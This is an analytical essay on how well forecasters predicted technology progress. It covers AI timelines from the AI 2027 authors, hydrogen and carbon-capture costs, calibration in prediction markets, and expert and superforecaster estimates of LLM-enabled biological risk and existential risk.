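Five forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed to the published timeline estimates, and theirs were the most conservative of the group. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay fully automated programming until 2032. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. Even after studying the specialists' models, then, these professional forecasters expected slower progress than the specialists did, much as superforecasters have tended to expect slower progress than AI experts.

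### How the authors graded the first year

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with actual events. For each quantity they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They averaged the results and put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

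| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date its valuation reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The average depends on how the authors weighted their predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI's abilities than the other measures, so they averaged by category instead, which gave between 58% and 66%. They were grading their own work, but this choice lowered their score.

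Some of the individual grades are also uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the authors intended, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one they published, which contained an error. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the authors said this grade was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so the comparison started from a figure they no longer believed.

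They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents existed but were unreliable and "struggled to get widespread usage", and programming agents caught on faster than general assistants. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, which matters for the plot, but the real gap was two months at most. Other predictions, such as that companies would train models to follow written rules, were already true when the scenario appeared.

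In a note from July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% on preliminary analysis of newer data.

Most of the authors expected the real world to move more slowly than the scenario, so a pace below 1 doesn't by itself mean that they were too optimistic. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated programming to superhuman AI would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is close to Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and earlier than Lifland's of 2031. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates back by up to a year. Even with that delay, progress in the first year was roughly in line with their expectations.

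### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless moved their forecasts later during 2025, partly because they had built a new model. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was 2035. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their medians for automated programming about a year and a half earlier, after faster progress than they had expected. FutureSearch moved its forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

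The largest change came in November 2026, after METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main estimate that the models' combined test score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. By that guess, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution (1 + 80% of 0.9).

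Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% even in the fastest version of their model.

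The earlier grade still stands, because it averaged many quantities, while the new claim is about one quantity at one company. The estimate also depends heavily on how METR judged the difficulty of its test questions. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 instead of 1.9, and at 1.1 AI would be adding almost nothing. But if the authors' new view is right, they were wrong in 2025 to move their dates later, and the forecasters who kept the latest dates were furthest off.

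### Comparing them with superforecasters

On benchmarks, the specialists' errors were mostly smaller than those of the earlier crowds. Their forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI 2025 survey, and their worst results came from forecasts that were too high. By contrast, the superforecasters in the XPT were too low on all four AI results that FRI highlighted.

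The two records are hard to compare because the forecasts were made at different times. XPT participants forecast two or three years ahead from 2022, while the survey's respondents forecast one year ahead, after two years of rapid and visible progress. Superforecasters might have done as well as the survey's respondents if they had answered the same questions at the same time.

FrontierMath is the closest LEAP and the survey came to asking the same question. LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected 31%, which was further from the result than the survey's 40%. But they started from a lower record and expected a rise of 12 points in about half a year, while the survey respondents who answered after o3 expected about 26 points in a full year. These two groups therefore predicted nearly the same rate of progress.

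Self-selection may also have helped the respondents, as it may have helped the XPT's experts, because people who already expected fast progress were more likely to read AI Digest and answer its survey. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the following year's benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner. This counts against the self-selection explanation, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

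## Technology outside AI: hydrogen, carbon capture and other milestones

In the XPT, superforecasters expected less progress than domain experts did in both AI and climate technology. AI progressed faster than either group expected. Climate technology progressed more slowly than both groups expected, so the superforecasters were closer on those questions.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture in the XPT

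One question was about the cost of green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, and another was about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the open air. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts with the figures for 2024.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome | Superforecasters' error | Experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
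| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

Hydrogen cost two-thirds more than the typical superforecaster expected and more than twice what the typical expert expected. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts, which made their error a quarter smaller on hydrogen and almost half smaller on carbon capture.

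The size of the superforecasters' lead over the experts on carbon capture depends on how we measure error. In tonnes, the experts' error was 1.9 times as large. On a ratio scale, both forecasts were very bad and the difference between them was small. The superforecasters' median was 32 times too high (5.0 doublings), and the experts' was 60 times too high (5.9 doublings).

A no-change forecast would have done far better than the superforecasters. Unless the yearly total fell between 2022 and 2024, the 2022 figure was between zero and 0.01 million tonnes, so the no-change forecast would have been off by at most 0.01 million tonnes, about a thirtieth of the superforecasters' error. It probably would have done better on hydrogen too, since it would have lost to the superforecasters only if the 2022 cost was below $4.50 or above $10.50.

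The superforecasters expected less growth in carbon capture than the experts did, but they did not assume the status quo would continue. Their median forecast implied that the total would grow at least 32-fold in about two years, from at most 0.01 million tonnes.

### The same lean, with opposite results

When two groups forecast different values, which group is closer depends only on which side of the midpoint the outcome falls. The midpoint between the two medians was $4.00 for hydrogen, so the superforecasters would be closer if the cost was any higher. For carbon capture it was 0.46 million tonnes, and they would be closer if the total was any lower. For an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, so the experts would be closer if it happened before the middle of 2032.

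The superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts on all six results that FRI highlighted, four on AI and two on climate technology. A forecaster who always lowered the experts' estimates of progress, whatever the technology, would have produced the same pattern. Someone who could tell fast-moving technologies from slow ones would have predicted more progress than the experts on AI and less on hydrogen. The superforecasters may have had separate and better reasons on each question, but the climate results don't show any particular insight into hydrogen or carbon capture.

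The experts' record has a similar weakness. They may have understood AI better than the superforecasters did, or they may expect more of their own fields than outsiders do. The second tendency would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology, where knowing the field evidently didn't prevent a 60-fold error.

The six results also provide less evidence than six independent results would, because the AI results probably share one cause and the two climate technologies may have fallen short for related reasons. They are closer to two surprises, in opposite directions, which is too little evidence to tell whose forecasts to trust on the next technology.

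More climate questions resolve in 2030, including further ones on hydrogen costs and direct air capture, and one on the share of electricity that comes from solar and wind. The solar and wind question could make for a more useful test than another round on hydrogen alone. If solar and wind grow faster than the experts expected while hydrogen stays expensive, a group that simply marks down every forecast will be wrong about solar and wind, but one that can tell the technologies apart could be closer on both.

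### A million questions on forecasting sites

Older technology forecasts add little to this record. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters had often stated their predictions too vaguely to judge. Forecasting sites avoid this problem by setting the rules for resolving each question in advance, and they have now resolved a very large number of questions.

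In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, published an analysis of these questions in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the analysis covers 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years in twelve fields, including technology, security, elections and geopolitics. Their horizons ranged from hours to several years.

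The forecasts come from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Most of these are prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract priced at 70 cents implies a 70% chance of the event, according to בליזובסקי (2026) in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, an article on an Israeli science site. Some platforms use real money and others play money or points.

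The researchers mainly tested *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a crowd gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the abstract's finding that "events assigned a probability of *p*% occurred approximately *p*% of the time". The pattern held on all the platforms and in many of the fields. It was already visible a quarter of the way through a contract's life, so it doesn't come only from last-minute prices on questions that news had almost settled.

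Good calibration overall can hide errors in a single field. Suppose technology made up 5% of the contracts, and prices there were six points too high on average. That would raise the average price across all contracts by only 0.3 points. When the researchers looked at the fields separately, they found that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated them in elections.

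In this study, technology forecasts erred in the same direction as forecasts on conflict and diplomacy, the kind of subject on which superforecasters earned their reputation. Election forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The direction of the errors therefore doesn't set technology apart from politics, though crowds may have had special difficulty with it in other ways.

### What overestimating technology means

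Whether a crowd overestimates or underestimates the chance of a yes depends on the question's wording. Suppose 100 contracts, each on whether a product will launch by December, trade at 20%, and 14 of the products launch. The crowd overestimated by six points. If the contracts had been on whether the product would *not* launch, they would have traded at 80%, 86 would have resolved yes, and the crowd would have underestimated by six points. So the finding is evidence about expectations of change only if most of the technology questions were about whether something new would happen. Questions with deadlines usually are, but a question can also be about whether a company will miss its target.

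On that reading, the finding agrees with the XPT's climate results and disagrees with its AI results. These results are compatible because forecasters can err in opposite directions within a field as wide as technology. In the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, for example, forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing hardware. The AI benchmark forecasts were also mostly about how far a number would move, and a crowd can expect too many launches while underestimating how good the launched products will be.

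A group that expected somewhat less change than these crowds would have been better calibrated on the average technology question. Superforecasters might be such a group, given how they differed from the experts in the XPT. But the *PNAS* study measured crowds of whoever chose to trade or register a forecast, not superforecasters specifically. Some of these people may have been superforecasters, but we can't identify them from the price.

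Removing the bias might not have improved the scores by much, either. If every forecast in a field is too high by the same amount, the Brier score gets worse by the square of that amount. An error of five points adds only 0.0025, and an error of ten points adds 0.01. The bias does more harm to someone who relies on the small probabilities, because a five-point error that turns a 5% chance into a 10% forecast doubles the estimated risk.

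### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a market that prices every sports team at 50%. If there are no draws, half of all teams win, so the prices are perfectly calibrated but useless. A market that priced one team in each game at 100% and was wrong on 1% of games would be less well calibrated, but it would have a better Brier score, 0.01 instead of 0.25.

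The Brier score combines both qualities, and a standard formula separates them. Put together all the forecasts that gave the same probability *pₖ*. Let *wₖ* be their share of all forecasts, *oₖ* how often the event happened among them, and *o* how often events happened overall. Then:

Brier score = Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*oₖ* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, which lowers the score, measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen.

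Suppose 20 of 100 technology milestones arrive on time. One forecaster gives all of them a 20% chance. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between milestones, and gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives 5% to 80 of the milestones, of which eight arrive, and 65% to the other 20, of which 12 arrive. Both probabilities are five points off, which adds 0.0025 to the 0.16, but separating the two groups subtracts 0.04. The second forecaster's score is therefore 0.1225, which makes these forecasts much more useful than the first forecaster's even though they are less well calibrated.

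In the *PNAS* study, accuracy improved as events approached, mainly because participants became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The second term in the formula grew, while the first was already small. Early in a contract's life, prices accurately reflected the uncertainty but gave less information about which events would happen.

*The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the study, concluded from the calibration result that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". That doesn't follow, because an early price can match the frequencies and still carry little information about the event, as the sports example shows. The published abstract makes the more cautious claim that pooled judgments contain meaningful information about uncertainty.

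Decker's own comparison is a stronger test because it uses Brier scores. In it, the markets consistently beat every other kind of forecast except sports gambling odds, which are themselves market prices. On geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, an Uppsala University system that forecasts combat deaths. Decker also found that markets with more money were not generally more accurate, and that adding money did not affect accuracy in the short run. More money may still improve accuracy in the long run, because traders who expect a large market have more reason to prepare.

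The mix of subjects makes any overall score harder to interpret. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* calculates that sports account for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. On Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80%. These figures are shares of money rather than questions, so they don't show the mix of subjects in the *PNAS* data. But they show that a platform's reputation for accuracy could rest mostly on subjects far from technology.

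### Disease outbreaks and research results

People now bet on scientific questions, including disease outbreaks and AI, as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that markets on infectious disease did worse than simple baseline forecasts. They had thought either result was possible, because traders are self-selected and typically know little epidemiology, but markets can react immediately to news that a standard forecasting model would miss.

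This is consistent with the finding that markets are well calibrated, because a market's prices can match how often events happen even when a simple rule better separates high-risk weeks from low-risk ones. It also resembles the XPT, where individual participants failed to beat the mechanical rules. A crowd's good record in other fields does not remove the need to check its technology forecasts against a simple rule.

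Studies of disease forecasting by non-traders tend to mix groups that a test of transfer needs to keep separate. *Chimeric forecasting*, a project on COVID-19 in the United States, invited every subscriber to Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, along with 16 experts who had several years' experience of studying or modelling infectious disease. The experts were a small convenience sample and may not be typical. The subscribers ranged from beginners to people with excellent records, so we can learn little from their pooled forecast about how much better people with good records forecast.

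*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* used Hypermind, the company that had run Steinhardt's benchmark contest. Hypermind's site showed participants the crowd's current forecast after they had made their first forecast. This gives weaker forecasters a good number to copy, which probably makes them more accurate, but it also means that their later forecasts partly measure the crowd's skill. Researchers who want to know whether an individual's skill carries over from one subject to another would do better to score the first forecasts.

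*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports forecasts of the results of studies in a social-science programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Participants forecast whether each hypothesis would succeed and how large the effect would be, in standard deviations. Of the 39 who both answered the survey and traded, 34 were academics, so this tested people close to the subject, not generalists.

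A market could correctly predict a positive result and still be far off on the size of the effect. For one hypothesis, the final market price gave an 89% chance of a positive result, and the result was positive. But the market's forecast for the effect size was −0.08, which is almost zero, and the actual effect was −1.40, which is very large. Scored only as a yes-or-no prediction, this forecast would look excellent. The XPT's technology forecasts might also have looked different if the questions had been yes-or-no. If the tournament had asked only whether green hydrogen would still cost more than $3 per kg in 2024, the median forecasts of both groups would have been on the right side.

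### Superforecasters against the markets

Among these projects, only the XPT reports certified superforecasters' technology forecasts separately. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has compared their forecasts with Polymarket's, but on central banks' decisions rather than technology. Karvetski made this comparison in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, after Polymarket's chief executive said on television that the platform was the most accurate thing mankind has. He concluded that the claim did not hold up against the forecasts of Good Judgment's professional superforecasters.

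Good Judgment, Karvetski's employer, chose the subject of the comparison. Central banks are also close to the economic questions on which the first superforecasters showed their skill. Beating Polymarket's prices there is further evidence that the skill lasts on familiar subjects, but we can't assume that the same people would beat the market on rocket launches or the cost of hydrogen. If they did, it could be because they expected less change, as when they beat the experts on carbon capture, and not because they knew more about the technology.

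## Biological risk from language models: a study with early answers

Researchers can rarely score forecasts of a catastrophe, but they can sometimes score forecasts of developments that would make one more likely. FRI asked experts and superforecasters how advances in large language models would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Within months, AI passed a test that most of them had not expected it to pass until after 2030. In a later survey, most forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory.

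### The questions and the answers

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Of the experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They came from leading molecular biology labs, think tanks, a biology research consortium, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. The workshops probably attract people who already worry about this risk.

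The main question was about the year 2028. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then made *conditional* forecasts, which are estimates that assume something else has happened. FRI gave them 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had a particular capability, and also asked about the effect of safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

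| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include protection against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. They also include a legal requirement that companies making custom genetic material check their customers and orders. The median expert expected the safeguards to remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added.

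FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. The two groups were further apart in the XPT. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a catastrophe from engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance, while the median biorisk expert gave it 3%.

The median risk estimate was lower for the influenza scenario (1.25%) than for a good test score (1.5%), which is odd if the test matters mainly as a sign of practical help. A good score only suggests that AI might help people in the laboratory, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that it does help half of all non-experts. The difference is small and medians from 46 people are imprecise, but the participants seem to have treated a good test score as about as alarming as real laboratory skill.

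### The test that AI passed early

The written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. FRI asked participants when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median participant said after 2030, and superforecasters and experts gave broadly similar dates.

TIME reported that the participants didn't know SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, was already testing AI systems on these questions. In April 2025 SecureBio's results showed that AI had reached the experts' level, and with FRI it found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a top-performing group of virologists. METR (2026) reports that o3 outscored 94% of individual experts on questions in their own specialties. By the winter of 2025–26, models from Google and Anthropic were also ahead of human experts on the test, according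 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. AI was therefore at the assumed level by early 2026, the date in FRI's scenario.

AI may already have had the capability while people were answering. TIME dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI had at least an early version of o3 when it announced the model that December, but nobody had published a passing score. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey. Published results do not establish an earlier date. Participants expected the capability to take at least five years, but it took a few months at most.

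Part of the error may have come from misjudging human performance rather than AI progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured how well human teams do on the test only after seeing the forecasts. Participants therefore had to guess the virologists' score as well as the pace of AI progress. Someone who overestimated the virologists would have given too late a date even if they forecast AI progress well.

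The result is further evidence that superforecasters underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, as they did in the XPT and LEAP. It is little help in judging whether domain experts do better, because FRI chose these experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, and the date depended mostly on how fast language models would improve. The experts weren't specialists in that either, and they made much the same error. AI researchers would have been a better comparison group.

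### What the early pass implied

Take a forecaster who gave exactly the median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test. The overall figure should be an average of the risk with a pass and the risk without one, weighted by how likely each is. If *c* is the chance of a pass by early 2026 and *r* is the risk without one, then:

0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*

Suppose the forecaster thought AI had a 10% chance of passing, which would be reasonable for someone who expected it to pass after 2030. Then *r* is about 0.17%. When AI passes, the forecaster should raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, or from one such epidemic every 333 years to one every 67. If AI had failed, the forecaster would have lowered the estimate only from 0.3% to 0.17%.

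The formula also means that the forecaster's *c* can't be more than 20%, since *r* can't be negative. Someone who kept the same two conditional risks but put the chance of a pass at 90% would have started with an overall risk of about 1.4%. By the forecaster's own reasoning, then, misjudging when AI would pass the benchmark made the overall estimate more than four times too low.

The calculation is exact only for a single forecaster who gave these answers, because a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other in this way. It also assumes that the forecaster learned nothing else relevant. For example, if companies and governments had adopted strong safeguards in the meantime, the right figure would be lower than 1.5%.

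The experts had given a conditional forecast, and most of them thought the condition was years away. In its headline, TIME wrongly attributed to them the claim that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. FRI told TIME it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as much as their answers implied.

### Why the wrong date doesn't refute the 1.5%

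The date of the pass and the risk after a pass are separate forecasts. An engineer might think a dam is very unlikely to fail this year and also predict that a failure would flood 200 houses. If the dam fails, the engineer was probably wrong about its strength, but the flood prediction may still be right.

Even so, the early pass is a reason to reconsider the 1.5%, though we can't tell from the date alone whether to raise or lower it. Participants who expected a pass after 2030 may have imagined AI that was also much better at practical tasks. A chatbot passed in 2025, which suggests that the test was easier than it looked and that a pass is less alarming. But if AI is improving faster than participants thought, the AI of 2028 will be well beyond the level they were asked to assume, and the risk that year could be higher than 1.5%.

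The outcome in 2028 probably won't settle it either, because a year without such an epidemic would favour an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.012 to 1.

A separate estimate is similar. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report by Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the FRI study, covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker. It puts the annual risk at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the skills for an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians. Their agreement is weak support because their estimates weren't independent of Righetti's analysis.

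### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The virology test consists of written questions, so a high score doesn't show that AI can help someone do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. It randomly divided them into a group with internet access and a group that also had several AI models, some without their usual safeguards. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

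*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The groups differ by one person, so the trial can't rule out that AI helped somewhat, but it does make a large effect unlikely.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

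| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were closest, but their forecast for the AI group was still too high. If the true success rate had been 16%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes well under 1% of the time.

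This is better evidence for transfer than the virology test, because the virologists did worst on a question in their own field. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), records doubts that skilled forecasters could stand in for experts on such technical and novel subjects, but on this question at least, the forecasters would have been the better choice.

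But the superforecasters' lead came mostly from expecting few novices to succeed, with or without AI. Judging by the medians, the superforecasters expected AI to add eight percentage points to the success rate, and the virologists expected ten. The actual difference was −1.4 points, so the two groups were almost equally wrong about the effect of AI. In relative terms the superforecasters expected a larger effect, since their forecast doubled with AI while the virologists' rose by a third. The superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had forecast 8% both with and without AI.

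The order of the groups is also less certain than it looks in the table. Parry and colleagues call it robust because it appeared in more than 75% of the samples they drew at random from the answers. That leaves a fair chance that another set of forecasters would have finished in a different order. The difference between the superforecasters and all the experts together was not statistically significant in either the AI group (p = 0.24) or the internet-only group (p = 0.73).

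Scores on a wider set of 12 questions about the trial show the same pattern. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. But the questions all concerned one trial in which the novices did badly, so low forecasts would have scored well on many of them, as they had on carbon capture.

### Risk estimates after the test and the trial

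The forecasters in the trial survey also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The virology test results had been public for months when they answered. If people had raised their estimates as the earlier study implied, the median should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline before AI passed the test. The survey used a slightly broader definition, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have raised the figure.

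The unchanged median doesn't show that anyone failed to update, because the two surveys had different samples. Some respondents may not have heard about the test, and others may have expected safeguards to limit the risk. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the median could easily differ between samples. Still, the unchanged median is a reason to doubt that forecasters think the test implies a fivefold increase in risk.

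The forecasters responded more to evidence about laboratory skill. Three months later, Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecaster gave a 1.3% risk when asked to imagine a future trial in which half of the participants succeeded, almost the same as the 1.25% that experts in the earlier study gave when assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

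Two largely separate surveys roughly agree on the risk if AI gives many beginners real laboratory skill. The weak point is the assumption that a model with a high test score will give beginners that skill, which the trial did not find with the models of mid-2025. The 1.5% risk estimated if a model passes the test was probably too high for those models, though it could still prove reasonable for 2028 if later ones are much more useful in practice.

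Forecasters expect only slow improvement. They predicted that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77 people, 7% is about five successes instead of four, so a repeat of the same size would show that the forecasters were wrong only if AI had become far more helpful than they expect.

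## Whether short-run accuracy shows whose existential-risk estimates to trust

In FRI's biology surveys, superforecasters and experts gave similar estimates of the risk. In the XPT their estimates differed, and the gap in percentage points was largest for AI. Nobody will be able to check the XPT estimates for decades, so FRI looked at whether the participants who were most accurate on the resolved questions tended to agree more with either group. It found no such tendency, but the test would probably have detected only a strong one.

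### The estimates for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined a *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The medians below are for 2100. The totals come from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from Hadshar, who co-wrote a post on AI risk with FRI. The rest come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with FRI's research director by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

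| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | AI |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | Nuclear |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | Relevant fields |

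Experts of every kind gave the 6% estimate for extinction from any cause, while only 29 AI experts gave the 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI, so the two figures don't show that experts attribute half of the extinction risk to AI. They are also easy to confuse because the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament.

Experts agreed with superforecasters about the risks from asteroids and similar dangers, which counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might exaggerate every small probability. Both groups seem to have used the long physical record that exists for those dangers, and they disagreed about risks that have no such record.

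Some decisions depend heavily on which group is right. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger from engineered viruses. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, speeding up science is a mistake if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for this to be true. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' forecasts.

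*The Extinction Tournament* points out that survival to 2100 would be weak evidence of whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.4% had been the better estimate. It would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 to 0.97). Even a century without any catastrophe would favour their 9% over the experts' 20% by only 1.14 to 1.

### Scoring people on questions that resolve soon

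The XPT's designers hoped to use participants' accuracy on questions about the next few years to decide whose views on 2100 should get more weight. If the most accurate participants had mostly said that extinction was very unlikely, readers would have had a reason to lower their own estimates.

Short-run accuracy can show whose existential-risk estimates to trust only if three conditions hold. The scores must reflect skill more than luck, that skill must carry over from questions about 2024 to questions about 2100, and the skilled forecasters must hold different views from everyone else, since otherwise giving them more weight changes nothing. The resolved questions can test only the third condition. Even if the views had differed, it would still have been uncertain whether short-range skill helps at long range.

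The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk. It also found that the correlation between accuracy and each estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant.

Karger had expected something like this, telling Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, before the scores were in, that the results would probably be "muddled". FRI had already found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had much the same median forecasts on short-run questions. People who give the same forecasts get the same scores, however the questions resolve. Morris, writing with FRI, concludes more generally that if worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, those results can't be used to tell who is right about 2100.

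For example, the median superforecaster expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. GPT-4 had cost $63 million by 2023, according to a leaked figure, so the superforecasters' median was already too low. But according to Karger, people with high and low cost forecasts did not disagree much about the danger from AI. An accurate cost forecast is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's risk estimate is better.

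The near-tie in accuracy between the groups also makes a correlation between accuracy and risk estimates less likely. Superforecasters gave lower risk estimates than experts, so if they had also been much more accurate, accuracy would have been correlated with low estimates across the whole sample. But the largest accuracy gap between any two groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. If superforecasters had led experts by that much and their risk estimates had been a full standard deviation lower, the correlation would be only about 0.04, assuming the two groups were the same size.

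### How much a near-zero correlation rules out

When two quantities are measured with error, the correlation between the measurements is weaker than the correlation between the quantities themselves. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real, lasting differences between people. If accuracy scores have reliability *a* and risk estimates have reliability *b*, then:

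observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates is 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, and the risk estimates contain no error. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. The table also shows the chance that a sample of all 169 people in the tournament would give a statistically significant result. The true correlations and reliabilities are assumptions, because FRI's summary does not give estimates of them.

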